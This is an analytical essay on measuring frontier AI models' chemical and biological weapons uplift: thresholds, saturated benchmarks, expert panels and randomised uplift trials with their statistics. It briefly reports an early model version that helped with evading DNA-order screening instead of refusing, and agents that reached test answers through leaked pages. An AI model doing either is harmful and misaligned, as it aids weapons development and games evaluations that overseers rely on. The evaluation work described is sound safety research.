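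A developer that has already applied safeguards as a precaution may also have less reason to determine whether its model is over the threshold. Finding that it is would change little, and finding that it isn't would only save some money. Nine months after releasing Opus 4, Anthropic was still substantially uncertain whether some of its models had crossed its thresholds.

I don't think this objection defeats precaution as a rule for a company's own safeguards, because the alternative is to wait for proof of a danger that nobody can safely test. But it is a good reason not to expect precaution to persuade other companies to follow. Developers could weaken the objection somewhat by publishing their estimate of the chance that a model is over the threshold, with their reasons, so that outsiders could dispute it.

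### Warning levels below the threshold

The way developers write biological thresholds also makes "not crossed" the easier conclusion to defend. To show that a model has crossed CB-2, evaluators need evidence that it could replace a rare specialist through most of a weapons project, but they can conclude that it hasn't by pointing to one important thing it still does badly. Because the evidence is nearly always incomplete, even honest evaluators will tend to conclude that the model hasn't crossed the threshold.

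One proposed remedy is to keep thresholds such as CB-1 and CB-2 but add warning levels between them. Each level would cover a particular bottleneck, such as planning or laboratory work, and would depend on something developers can measure, for example how long people take to finish a task with the model's help or how much an expert has to correct. The developer would decide in advance which result triggers which safeguards.

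In Anthropic's 16-hour planning exercise, the graders' estimate rose from 8.4 working days to 15 with Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic could have used this exercise to set a warning level. If it had set the level at 10 days, with an outside review as the response, Mythos 5.2 would have triggered the review without anyone first having to decide whether it could replace a world-leading specialist. Outsiders would also have known what the 15-day figure meant for Anthropic's decision.

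A missing piece of evidence would then matter less, since the warning level covers only one bottleneck. If the developer didn't respond to a result it had named as a reason to respond, it would have to explain why. Google DeepMind's alert thresholds and tracked levels already serve part of this purpose, but outsiders can't check them without published figures.

Warning levels have problems too. Removing one bottleneck may barely change an attacker's overall chance of success, so responding to a single warning should take fairly little time or money. Somebody also has to choose the 10-day figure, and could quietly change it to 20 after seeing the results.

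Barnett and Thiergart raise a more basic difficulty, which is that an early warning is useful only if the warning sign appears well before the dangerous ability. The gap may be smaller than evaluators expect, or a single improvement in training could produce both at once. Astra is a worrying example. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded against 1 of 22 targets on a test of breaking software like that in OpenAI's own internal systems, and Astra succeeded against 10. OpenAI rated Sol High and Astra Critical, so a warning level between the two would have been useful only if OpenAI had tested unfinished versions of Astra often enough to catch one at that level.

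## When models reach the top of the test

As models improve, more harmless models reach the cutoff of a rule-out evaluation, until the test clears hardly any of them. Evaluators then learn almost nothing from the test, because a high score is only weak evidence of danger.

In the earlier worked example, 20% of models were over the threshold. The cutoff was low enough that 95% of those models reached it, along with 60% of the others. Suppose the others have improved, and 95% of them now reach it too. Among 1,000 models, the results would look like this:

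| | Over the threshold | Under the threshold | Chance of being over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the cutoff | 190 | 760 | 190 of 950, or 20% |
| Stay below the cutoff | 10 | 40 | 10 of 50, or 20% |

The evaluators' initial estimate of 20% does not change, whatever the score. A result can change the estimate only if dangerous and harmless models get that result at different rates, and here the rates are the same.

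The dangerous models would probably have improved too. If 99% of them reached the cutoff, a score below it would still be reassuring, because the model would have a 5% chance of being over the threshold. But only about 4 models in 100 would score below the cutoff.

Something like this happened when Anthropic tested how well Claude Mythos 5.1 could plan and run a simulated influence campaign. The helpful-only version scored in the range that Anthropic associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because models seemed to have reached the top of the test and because the people they were influencing were simulated. This is a reasonable reading of a high score on a rule-out evaluation. But if a developer treats low scores as reassuring and high scores as inconclusive, no score can count as evidence that the model is dangerous, so the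 developer needs other evidence before it can call the model safe.

### How fast models outgrew the biology tests

A cutoff can stop being useful long before models reach the benchmark's ceiling. Once Claude Sonnet 3.7 had beaten the virologists' average on the Virology Capabilities Test, leading models could no longer be cleared by scoring below a cutoff set at that average. The test could still rank models, and scores kept rising. The figures for the first two models below come from *Section 2*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview.

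| Release | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 48.3% |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 57.4% |
| June 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 | 56% (59% on the updated version) |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 59% (55% on the updated version) |
| September 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.1 | 58% (updated version) |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | About 61% |

SecureBio measured the last score with its own set-up, so small differences between rows mean little. Scores rose nine points in two months, then only about four points over the next seven months.

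The strict marking makes it hard to judge how much room is left above 61%. If a question has five statements and the model judges each one correctly 90% of the time, independently, it gets the whole question right only 59% of the time. Leading models may therefore be closer to the top than they appear. Mistakes in the answer key would also lower the ceiling. If the key were wrong about one statement in twenty, even a perfect virologist would score only about 77%.

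The long virology tasks also no longer separate the best models. Mythos Preview scored 94% on one of them in April, while the newer Mythos 5.1 scored below 90% on both in September.

### SecureBio's assessment of GPT-6.2 Astra

SecureBio found no "distinct step change" in biological ability when it tested GPT-6.2 Astra before release. It tested four versions of the model that differed only in their safeguards, and they scored from about 59% to 62% on the Virology Capabilities Test. The model's small gain over GPT-6 Astra was no larger than that spread. On a longer task about evading the screening of DNA orders, GPT-6.2 Astra without safeguards scored 69.8%, slightly below its predecessor's 72.8%.

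SecureBio gave the model the same screening task with OpenAI's separate biology filters switched off, to see whether the model itself would refuse. Its most important finding was that an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra refused only 2.1% of requests, whereas earlier pre-release models had refused all of them. In some cases the early version replaced the dangerous sequence with a harmless one and then helped, and SecureBio warned that the same advice could still work for a dangerous sequence. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a version that refused every request. The versions with all their production safeguards had refused throughout.

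OpenAI already treated its leading models as High in biology, so another high score was unlikely to change which safeguards it used. The refusal test found a weakness that OpenAI could fix before release. Once a developer accepts that its models may be over a threshold, an outside evaluator with only a few weeks should probably test the safeguards rather than confirm the capability again.

### Four reasons for a high score

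The simplest explanation for a high score is that the model has the ability. Evaluators can check this by writing new questions to the same standard or by testing the same knowledge in a different format. If the score holds up, as GPT-6.2 Astra's did on SecureBio's version of the test with fewer shortcuts, the model has probably not just learned the quirks of one test.

The test may also be too easy, so that a model can do well without the ability that the threshold describes. Evaluators can check for this by looking at which other models do well. In October 2026, Anthropic (2026) reported that Claude Haiku 5.5, its small, fast model, had beaten Mythos 5.1 on the prediction part of the RNA test. Haiku 5.5 struggled to use its predictions to design new sequences and did badly on longer research tasks, and Anthropic judged it well below Mythos 5.1 in this area overall. Good predictions are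 therefore poor evidence that a model could replace a specialist. For multiple-choice tests, evaluators can also hide the question and show only the possible answers. A model that still does better than chance is getting clues from the wording.

A third possibility is that the model saw the answers in training. Evaluators can check for this by comparing its scores on published and unpublished questions of the same difficulty. Suppose a model scores 90% on the published questions and 70% on the unpublished ones. If it always gets a memorised question right and otherwise succeeds 70% of the time, the share it has memorised, m, satisfies m + 0.7(1 − m) = 0.9. This gives m = 2/3, so a gap of 20 points could mean that the model has memorised most of the published test. With only 50 unpublished questions, though, the 70% has a margin of error of about 13 points, so a set that small can reveal only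 extensive memorisation.

A model with internet access can also find the answers during the test. After releasing Opus 4.6, Anthropic improved its method for detecting this and found 11 more cases on BrowseComp, a test of web research, in which a team of agents had reached the answer by an unintended route. Anthropic blocked the leaked pages and reran those problems, and the agents still solved 8 of the 11. The overall score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. Anthropic could tell that the leaks had little effect on the score only because it had kept records of how the agents found their answers.

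Finally, the test may contain errors. A wrong answer key usually lowers a strong model's score, while careless grading can raise it, as it may have done on the DNA screening test. Anthropic found that every model got full marks on two of that test's five criteria, so those two no longer distinguish between models. Experts can find errors by marking a sample of answers themselves. They could start with questions where several strong models agree on an answer that differs from the key.

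The right response depends on which explanation is correct. If the answers leaked, evaluators can keep the design and write new questions. If the test was too easy, new questions of the same kind won't help. If the model really has the ability, the developer should consider safeguards as well as the next test.

### Replacing an outgrown test

Unpublished questions are the most direct remedy for leaked answers. Dyno Therapeutics supplies Anthropic with two tests built on unpublished data. One is the RNA task. In the other, the model estimates the probability that each of 1,000 altered shells of AAV, a virus used in gene therapy, will assemble properly. The score is the chance that the model rates a randomly chosen working shell above a randomly chosen faulty one. Anthropic's benchmark is the score of a simple application of ESM-2, an AI model trained on protein sequences.

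Mythos 5.1 beat ESM-2 using only its own reasoning, with no example results to learn from and one chance to submit its predictions. This makes memorisation an unlikely explanation. But nobody has given the task to human experts, so the result doesn't show how the model compares with the specialists CB-2 is about.

Private tests can also become less useful for telling models apart. Anthropic used to report the best RNA sequence that a model designed and how well the model predicted the whole test set. It found that other measures separated recent models better, so it now also reports the median design and the predictions for the top 5% of sequences. This gets more information from an old test with little extra work. Anthropic still applies its benchmarks to the original measures, which keeps results comparable with earlier ones but distinguishes recent models less well.

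Evaluators can also set longer and messier problems. Anthropic's *Evaluating Claude For Bioinformatics With BioMysteryBench* describes a test in which the model analyses real biological datasets. Anthropic built it because existing tests did not quite measure whether a model could find creative solutions to open-ended research problems. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new benchmark claims Claude can match human experts in bioinformatics*, Mythos Preview solved 82.6% of the problems that human experts could solve and 29.6% of those that none of the experts who tried them could solve. The small model Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 36.8% and 5.2% of the same two groups.

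The second group of problems leaves models a lot of room to improve, but it is hard to say what score would be dangerous. Evaluators can't base the cutoff on expert performance because the experts scored zero. A model that solves 30% of these problems is remarkably good at data analysis, but that may not be the skill a weapons team lacks.

Developers can also keep the test and raise the cutoff. If OpenAI raised its cutoff for the Virology Capabilities Test from 31% to 70%, GPT-6.2 Astra would stay below it, but the model would give novices as much help as before. A higher cutoff is justified if evidence from people shows that the old one was too low, or if the evaluators are now testing for a different threshold. Anthropic already treats its leading models as having reached CB-1, so it has good reason to move on to harder tests for CB-2. But it would be a mistake to treat reassuring results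 on those tests as reassurance about CB-1.

The remaining option is to ask experts. In February 2026, Anthropic said that Opus 4.6 had roughly reached the cutoffs the company used to rule out a higher threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic relied mainly on its staff's impressions instead, and expected expert judgment to become more important. By September, expert judgment also determined the conclusion on novel weapons.

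### How Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.1 was below CB-2

Anthropic's case that Mythos 5.1 could not replace a world-leading specialist, as CB-2 requires, depended on several exercises with people.

In the first, specialists worked with the model on catastrophic scenarios and rated how much it helped and how feasible the result was. The biologists' median rating for help was 2 out of 4. Those who had also tested its predecessor, Mythos 5, rated the new model the same or lower, even though it scored modestly higher on Anthropic's evaluations overall. No expert in biology or chemistry gave it a 4, the level of a world-leading expert, but the experts considered most of the scenarios largely feasible.

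The second exercise tested whether generalists using the model could match specialists. Anthropic ran it with Frontier Design Group, which paired five biologists with people skilled at using language models. The pairs had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Two of the biologists specialized in plant disease, and the other three were general microbiologists.

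The specialist teams did slightly better overall, but the graders couldn't reliably tell which plans came from specialists. The best generalist team beat one specialist team on every measure and got the highest score for innovation. Frontier Design Group concluded that the generalists had largely overcome their lack of expertise, and Anthropic agreed.

This result seems to point towards CB-2, since that threshold is about doing without rare experts, but it isn't strong evidence. A specialist in plant disease may not be one of the world's best experts, and the teams only wrote plans. The model also missed a drawback of combining certain resistance genes, which the specialists noticed. Five teams are too few to settle the matter, because specialists with no advantage would still take the top two places one time in ten.

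In the third exercise, a group of Anthropic's science fellows tried to design a dangerous agent with the model's help. The model contributed a great deal to the design, but experts rated the plans only marginally feasible because the laboratory protocols and practical arrangements had significant gaps. The fellows also found that they needed their own expertise to ask useful questions.

Anthropic concluded that four weaknesses kept the model below CB-2. The model rarely produced new ideas and tended to return to the same design however people prompted it. It accepted a user's framing and gave overly optimistic plans until someone challenged them. It sometimes misreported what published studies had found, though it almost never invented a citation. It also gave confident estimates that turned out to be guesses, or plans that ignored limits on space and staff.

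These weaknesses are good reasons to think that the model can't replace a leading specialist, because a team without one would not notice many of its mistakes. But Anthropic acknowledges that better prompts and tools partly correct the weaknesses. The most lasting one is probably the lack of new ideas, which persisted even when people worked hard to overcome it.

### What the outside reviewers objected to

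The independent reviewers who questioned the RNA task's token budget accepted Anthropic's conclusion on the public evidence. They mainly objected that the conclusion depended too much on the opinions of a few people. By their reading, fewer than ten people may have taken part in the expert exercises, and only three of them assessed help with chemical weapons.

Using more experts makes it less likely that they all underrate the model. Suppose the model deserves a 4, but each expert has only a 30% chance of recognising this because it is difficult to draw out the model's best work. The chance that none of three experts gives it a 4 is 0.7³, or 34%. With nine experts, it falls to 4%. The benefit of adding experts is smaller if they all use the same version of the model and make similar mistakes with it.

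The reviewers also objected that Anthropic had disclosed no independent assessment of the model's chemical and biological risk. Outside specialists took part in its exercises, but Anthropic interpreted the results itself. For AI research, by contrast, METR tested the model and reported findings consistent with Anthropic's. The reviewers suggested that an outside organisation should at least see all the unpublished evidence, ask follow-up questions and publish its own conclusion, as SecureBio had done for one of Anthropic's risk reports.

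This is a reasonable request, especially since Anthropic admits some uncertainty. An outside assessor could check whether the transcripts support the weaknesses Anthropic describes, although the panel would still have only three chemists. The assessor, who would have no product to release, could also say how close the decision was.

The decision has also affected later models. Three weeks after releasing Mythos 5.1, Anthropic placed Opus 5.5 below CB-2, partly because it had not improved on several of the same weaknesses. Anthropic then placed Sonnet 5.5 below the threshold because it was less capable than Opus 5.5 on most tests. For Haiku 5.5, Anthropic ran only automated tests and reasoned that the model was weaker than others it had already placed below CB-2. These comparisons are sensible and save a lot of expert time. But if the experts were wrong about the strongest models, the case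 for placing the weaker ones below CB-2 loses much of its support.

### How much to rely on experts

The November exercise for Claude Mythos 5.2 was larger, which partly answers the objection about numbers. It had two scenarios with 16 participants each, one about viruses that infect bacteria and one about rare-earth metals. According to the system card, as quoted by Mowshowitz, no report had yet scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model still overestimated how new its ideas were and cited studies that had little to do with the problem. Mowshowitz doubts that this method would give warning before a model overcomes these failures.

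Unlike a benchmark, expert judgment has no fixed ceiling. When a model can answer every question on a list, an expert can ask a harder one or notice a kind of mistake that nobody had thought to test for. Anthropic found two of the four disqualifying weaknesses of Mythos 5.1 this way. However, an expert may mistake a very original idea for an error because they don't understand it, and experts will need more time to check plans as they get longer and more technical.

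Developers may not have time to run a 16-hour exercise for each new model. A benchmark can run overnight, but the exercise also requires recruitment, preparation and grading, and Anthropic released Opus 5.5 only three weeks after Mythos 5.1. The reviewers expect such exercises to become impractical if progress speeds up, and they want developers to build new automated tests aimed at the main obstacles to making a weapon.

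Expert ratings are also hard to repeat. When chemists disagree as widely as the three who rated Mythos 5.1, the difference could come from the model, the scenarios or the chemists' skill at prompting. Evaluators could reduce this problem by having the same experts test successive models without knowing which is which, and by including an older model each time. If the experts also rated the older model higher than before, the increase would reflect a change in their standards rather than a more capable new model. Graders could also assess plans written by world-leading specialists alongside the model's, which would directly test the comparison in CB-2.

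For now, experts are the best available source of evidence on CB-2, and benchmarks can help evaluators decide when to consult them. But neither can fully show how much difference a model makes. In the November exercise, 13 of the 16 participants in one scenario and 14 of the 16 in the other said they could not have finished in 16 hours without Mythos 5.2. They may be right, but people often misjudge what they could have done without a tool they have just used. Measuring the difference requires a second group that works without the model.

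## Trials that measure how much a model helps people

An uplift study adds that second group. It gives the most direct evidence available on thresholds such as CB-1, which concern how much a model helps people.

### Designing the comparison

Participants should resemble the people the threshold describes. For CB-1 that means people with a basic technical background, so evaluators would learn little from a study of virologists. Some studies include several skill levels so that researchers can see whether beginners gain more than people who already know the field. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* describes a trial in which 157 people in different skill tiers attempted hacking challenges, half of them with AI tools.

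Researchers should assign people to the two groups at random. If participants could choose, the most enthusiastic might pick the model, and researchers would mistake the effect of their enthusiasm for uplift. Random assignment evens out such differences in large groups, but two groups of eight can easily differ by chance.

Each participant can instead do some tasks with the model and others without it. Researchers then compare each person's results with and without the model, so they need fewer participants. But someone may learn biology from the model during one task and use that knowledge in a later task without the model, which makes the model look less useful than it is.

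The comparison group is usually allowed to search the internet but not to use AI, and this rule has become hard to enforce. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, points out that search engines now include AI, and that participants can consult a chatbot after hours or swap tips with the other group. If a model raises the success rate from 10% to 20%, but a fifth of the comparison group secretly uses it, that group's success rate will be 12%, and the researchers will measure a gain of 8 points instead of 10.

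Researchers also have to decide what counts as success. They can measure a physical product, mark a written plan or count correct answers. The markers should not know which group a participant was in, because they may mark more generously if they expect that group to do well. Participants always know their own group, because they can tell whether they have a chatbot. *STREAM (ChemBio)* warns that incentives may have a dramatic effect on performance. A participant who earns the same hourly wage even for a poor answer may try much less hard than a determined attacker would.

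Careful researchers register their main outcome and their method of analysis before they see any results. Otherwise they could measure twenty things and report only the one that came out best.

### Ratios and differences

Researchers can state uplift as the ratio of the success rate with the model to the rate without it, or as the difference between the two rates. Some instead use an odds ratio, which is the ratio of the odds of success with and without the model. The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a success rate of 80% means odds of 4 to 1.

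| Success without the model | Success with the model | Ratio | Difference | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 2 | 1 point | 2.0 |
| 40% | 80% | 2 | 40 points | 6.0 |

Both rows show a twofold uplift, but among 1,000 people who try, the first model adds 10 successes and the second adds 400. The odds ratio is close to the ordinary ratio when success is rare and much larger when success is common, so a reader who mistakes the odds ratio for the ordinary ratio can badly overestimate the uplift.

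The highest possible ratio also depends on the comparison group's success rate, which is why no model could have reached the fivefold uplift that Anthropic had set as its sign of significant additional risk. If 2% of the comparison group succeeded, even a fiftyfold uplift would be possible. If nobody succeeds without the model, the ratio is undefined. Reporting both success rates avoids these problems, because readers can calculate whichever measure they need.

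### Anthropic's planning trial

In Anthropic's 2025 trial, participants had two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. Each group had 8 to 10 people, all recruited from outside the company. Those with a Claude model could also use its tools for extended reasoning and research. Deloitte graded the plans.

| Group | Average score | Ratio to the internet-only group | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
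| Internet only | 25% | | |
| With Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% | 1.70 | 17 points |
| With Claude Opus 4 | 63% | 2.53 | 38 points |

The ratio for Opus 4 was 2.53, below Anthropic's limit of 2.8, but the groups were too small to show whether the true ratio was also below the limit. Anthropic reports both the 63% and the 25% as plus or minus 13 points. If those are standard deviations and each group had nine people, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio is roughly 1.8 to 3.6. Anthropic was right not to treat 2.53 as safely below the limit.

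The order of the results is more reassuring about the method. Under Deloitte's updated marking scheme, the older Claude Sonnet 3.7 had a ratio of 1.53, so the three models ranked in the order expected from their general ability. Noise alone would produce this order one time in six, so the ranking is modest evidence that the scores reflected more than noise.

It is harder to say what the scores meant for an attacker. A plan that scores 63% isn't two and a half times as likely to work as one that scores 25%. Every plan contained critical failures, so all the groups would have scored zero if success had meant a workable plan. Anthropic acknowledges that text-based trials are much weaker stand-ins for the real thing, but it kept a similar limit to be cautious.

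### The Active Site laboratory trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested practical skill directly. The researchers' organisation, Active Site, recruited 153 people around Boston with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half studied a biological subject. From late June to August 2025, participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions each.

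Everyone first received four hours of training in how to use language models. The researchers then randomly assigned 76 people to a group with internet access only. The other 77 also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that block dangerous requests. Software blocked AI tools for the internet group, including the AI summaries in search results. Four of the 76 later admitted to using AI occasionally, but leaving them out did not change any conclusion.

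The tasks used harmless materials and represented parts of the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to work out which methods and materials to use. They could attempt the tasks as often as they liked. The staff who measured the samples did not know who had used a model.

The main outcome was success at all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Only 4 of the 77 people with models succeeded at all three (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 with the internet alone (6.6%). The table also gives results for each task.

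| Outcome | Difference with models | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | −1.4 points | −9.9 to 6.9 |
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | +4.2 points | −8.6 to 16.9 |
| Growing cells | +13.6 points | −1.8 to 28.1 |
| Assembling DNA | −2.8 points | −14.9 to 9.2 |
| Producing a harmless virus | +6.3 points | −5.2 to 17.8 |
| Measuring RNA | +3.8 points | −5.6 to 13.4 |

Models seemed to help most with growing cells, where 68.8% of the group with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group. The difference fell just short of statistical significance (P = 0.059, against the usual threshold of 0.05). People with models also succeeded about six days sooner on average.

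Among the 128 participants who attended at least 35 sessions, the gap in cell culture was larger (79.7% against 62.5%) and statistically significant. Leaving out people who dropped out can mislead, because whether they had a model may have affected who gave up, but this is only a mild worry here because 64 people remained in each group. A bigger problem is that the researchers tested four individual tasks as secondary outcomes without correcting for the number of tests. If the models made no difference and the tests were independent, at least one of the four would be significant about 19% of the time.

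The researchers also tracked how far people got in each task. At 21 of the 22 steps, a larger share of the group with models had reached that step than of the group without. This is weaker evidence than 21 separate results would be, because anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has also passed the first four. Using a statistical model that allowed for this, the researchers estimated the probability that AI helped people get further at between 81% and 96%, depending on the task.

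Hong and colleagues also pooled all five tasks and estimated that AI would make a novice 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. For the three core tasks together, the estimate was 1.3. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had succeeded, so it deserves less weight than the main outcome. But it uses far more of the evidence, because the main outcome depends on just nine people.

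The participants' impressions would have been a poor substitute for the comparison. Between the second week and the eighth, people with models came to see them as less helpful, while people without models became more convinced that one would have helped.

### What the laboratory trial could detect

The power of a trial is the chance that it gives a significant result when there is a real effect of a certain size. Active Site planned for 90% power. Based on pilot work, the team expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the group with models to complete the core tasks. About 75 people per group would have been enough to detect that gap. Experts and professional forecasters predicted 12% and 27%. The tasks were much harder for novices than anyone had expected.

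A standard approximation shows what the trial could still detect. Let p₁ be the success rate without a model, p₂ the rate with one, and n the number of people in each group. For an 80% chance of a significant result, the difference has to satisfy

p₂ − p₁ = 2.49 × √([p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / n)

The 2.49 is the sum of 1.645, from testing only for an improvement at the 5% level, and 0.84, from requiring 80% power. With p₁ = 0.066 and n = 77, the two sides are equal when p₂ is about 0.20. AI would have had to triple the success rate, from 6.6% to roughly 20%, for the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. The team used an exact test, which is slightly stricter, so the required rate is probably about one percentage point higher.

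Four of the 77 people with models completed the core tasks, compared with five people in the internet group. Given those five successes, at least 13 people with models would have had to complete the tasks for the result to count as significant.

The trial could easily have missed a smaller effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that if AI had doubled the odds of success, raising the success rate to about 12%, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of finding a statistically significant difference.

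The same formula gives the trial size needed to test a precise threshold, such as the earlier example that defined "significantly help" as a rise of at least five percentage points in the share of novices who complete every stage. To detect a rise from 6.6% to 11.6% with 80% power, researchers would need about 400 people in each group, more than five times as many as Active Site had. A rise from 1% to 2% would take about 1,800 per group, while about 16 would be enough for a rise from 40% to 80%. Trials are therefore least able to detect a model's help on the hardest tasks, and making a biological weapon is presumably harder than any task in Active Site's trial.

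Researchers can gain statistical power by choosing easier tasks or counting partial progress, but the results are then weaker evidence of whether a novice could finish. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), which reports on a small pilot, argues that uplift studies should give up on statistical power and formal tests. It recommends describing in detail how AI changes what people do, arguing that regulators and designers don't currently need a single go-or-no-go answer. Such descriptions help identify which steps a model makes easier, but a developer that has promised to act at a threshold needs a go-or-no-go answer, and a description of eight or ten people won't provide it.

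### Why "no significant difference" is not "no uplift"

The P value for the main outcome was 0.76, meaning that if the models had made no difference, a result at least as favourable to them would have occurred about 76% of the time. The trial therefore gave no reason to reject the idea that AI doesn't help, but other explanations also fit the data.

The 95% interval for AI's effect on the success rate runs from a loss of 9.9 percentage points to a gain of 6.9, which would raise the rate from 6.6% to 13.5%. The data are compatible with AI doubling a novice's chance of completing the core tasks, and also with AI making novices much less likely to complete them. Zero uplift is only one value in this range, so the trial does not show that AI gives no uplift.

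The result was still informative, because the 15-point gain that the forecasters had predicted and the gain of almost 22 points that the team had planned for both lie well outside the interval. A co-author of the trial, writing for METR (2026), reports that the result surprised most experts and forecasters, and that several of them lowered their estimates of the current risk somewhat. This was reasonable, because they had overestimated how many novices would succeed even without AI. A reliable figure for this baseline will also make later trials easier to plan and interpret.

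To rule out a capability with a trial, a developer should choose the largest acceptable uplift in advance and then check whether the whole interval lies below it. Active Site's trial would have ruled out dangerous uplift for these novices, tasks and models if the limit had been 10 points, but not if it had been 5. A developer that looked only for a statistically significant difference would have a perverse incentive to run small trials, because they are less likely to find one.

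### Answering biology questions at a computer

A study by the data company Scale AI and SecureBio found a much larger effect. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices computer-based problems from eight biology tests, with up to 13 hours for the longest. They compared people who had only the internet with people who could also use several leading models from 2025 and check one against another.

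The study had two cohorts. Ten people from mostly non-scientific backgrounds, such as English, film and psychology, answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, alternating between tasks with AI and tasks without it. Another 47 people with technical backgrounds and programming experience worked on long coding tasks. Each usually did one task, with or without AI.

Overall, Zhang and colleagues found that novices' accuracy rose from about 5% to a little over 17% with AI, a large uplift of roughly 3.4-fold. They report that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate, with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87, but the interval is for an odds ratio, so the 4.16 is best read as one too. Even the bottom of the interval is far above 1.

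The results for individual tests show again how much depends on the choice between ratios and differences.

| Test | Internet only | With AI | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% | 5.4 | 22.6 points |
| Questions on human pathogens | 10.4% | 41.3% | 4.0 | 30.9 points |
| Coding task on gene fragments | 16.7% | 77.8% | 4.7 | 61.1 points |
| Long virology task | 58.2% | 53.4% | 0.9 | −4.8 points |

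AI helped most on the Virology Capabilities Test when measured by ratio, and most on the coding task when measured by difference. The 5.1% that novices scored on the virology test without AI is about what someone could get by guessing, so the ratio compares people who had some idea of the answer with people who had almost none. It may be more meaningful to compare novices with AI to the virologists, who averaged about 22% on this test and scored lower than the novices with AI. Novices with AI also beat experts on two of the other three tests with expert scores, but not on the molecular biology test.

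The long virology task was the only exception among the eight tests. The researchers had given every participant the paper the task was based on, so people without AI did not have to find the most important source themselves. If that explains the result, much of the uplift on other tasks may have come from finding the right information quickly. But only about 15 people did this task, and a difference of 5 points in such a small group could easily be due to chance.

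The small number of participants is the main weakness of the rest of the study too. The ten people in the first cohort answered many questions, which gives a precise estimate of how much AI helped those ten but weaker evidence about novices in general. Participants alternated between conditions, so a talented participant could not make one group look better, but alternating doesn't make ten people representative of everyone who might misuse a model. Because the researchers paid participants by the hour and most of the first cohort worked on site, they had little reason to cheat, and perhaps little reason to persist at a hard question without help.

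Unlike Anthropic and Active Site, the researchers did not arrange for the models' safeguards to be off. About 90% of participants with AI gave no sign of trouble getting past them, though some may never have asked anything that a model would refuse. Still, the safeguards clearly did not prevent a large uplift on these questions.

The models in this study came from about the same period as those in Active Site's trial, so the gap between the fourfold and 1.4-fold effects must have other causes. One is presumably that answering questions on a screen takes no manual skill.

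### Trials with newer models

All three studies tested models from 2025, and models have improved a great deal since. In 2026, Anthropic ran two further uplift trials for Claude Mythos Preview, one on virology protocols and one on catastrophic biological scenarios. According to *Section 2*, people in the virology trial made an average of 4.3 critical failures with Mythos Preview, 6.6 with Claude Opus 4.6 and 5.6 with the older Claude Opus 4.5. Nobody produced a complete protocol. In the other trial, the judges found no plan that was both highly uplifted and likely to succeed.

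A fall in the average number of critical failures can matter even if one is enough to stop an attempt and everyone still makes several. Suppose that failures occur independently, so that their number follows a Poisson distribution. The chance of a plan with no failures is then e^−6.6, or about 1 in 700, with Opus 4.6, and e^−4.3, or about 1 in 70, with Mythos Preview. Flawless plans would be about ten times as common after a drop of a third in the average, yet a trial with a few dozen participants would probably not contain a single one. Real failures are unlikely to be independent, so these figures are only illustrative, but they show why an average can be more informative than a count of complete successes.

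Small differences between the averages are also hard to interpret. People did worse with Opus 4.6 than with the older Opus 4.5, but the newer model may have been less helpful for this task, or the participants who used it may have been less skilled.

Even well-funded trials struggle to keep up with model releases. RAND's hacking trial ran until January 2026, but the models it tested included OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7, all released in 2025. Four new frontier models came out during Active Site's trial. Its participants got access to GPT-5 on day 28 and Claude Opus 4.1 on day 35, so the result describes a mixture of models.

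According to METR, Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year. That is comparable to the cost of a good benchmark. The Virology Capabilities Test cost an estimated $0.4 million, and LAB-Bench an estimated $2.9 million. People who can run such a trial well are scarcer than money. Most of the costs are fixed, so once researchers have recruited participants, they can add another model fairly cheaply.

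The trial's co-author from METR proposes running a large trial about every six months and using benchmarks for the releases in between. Each trial would show whether the benchmarks still predicted real help. Developers would prepare safeguards in advance and switch them on as soon as a trial showed they were needed. Trials of whether AI helps expert teams develop new weapons would be harder still, because experts are difficult to recruit and there is no standard protocol to judge novel research against.

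Under this schedule, a model may be on the market for months before a trial shows that it is dangerous. That may be tolerable if the developer can tighten the safeguards afterwards and misuse in the meantime is unlikely. The schedule doesn't work for a model whose weights anyone can download, because the developer can't withdraw the downloaded copies.

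## Calibrating tests against human trials

If large trials happen only every six months, developers will have to rely on benchmarks for the releases in between. Calibrating those benchmarks against the trials would show how much uplift a given score corresponds to. If a score of 60% on some biology test reliably corresponded to an uplift of 10 percentage points, a developer could run the test overnight and estimate the result of a months-long trial. The cutoff would then depend on how much help people get, which an expert's average score doesn't measure.

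### From a score to an amount of uplift

Researchers first choose several models of very different ability, because they can learn little about how uplift changes with the score from models that score alike. They run the benchmark on each model and give each model to a group of people in a trial that measures uplift. They fit a line or curve that relates uplift to the score. The developer decides how much uplift it would tolerate, and the cutoff is the score at which the curve reaches that amount. Finally, the researchers check the curve on a model they didn't use to fit it.

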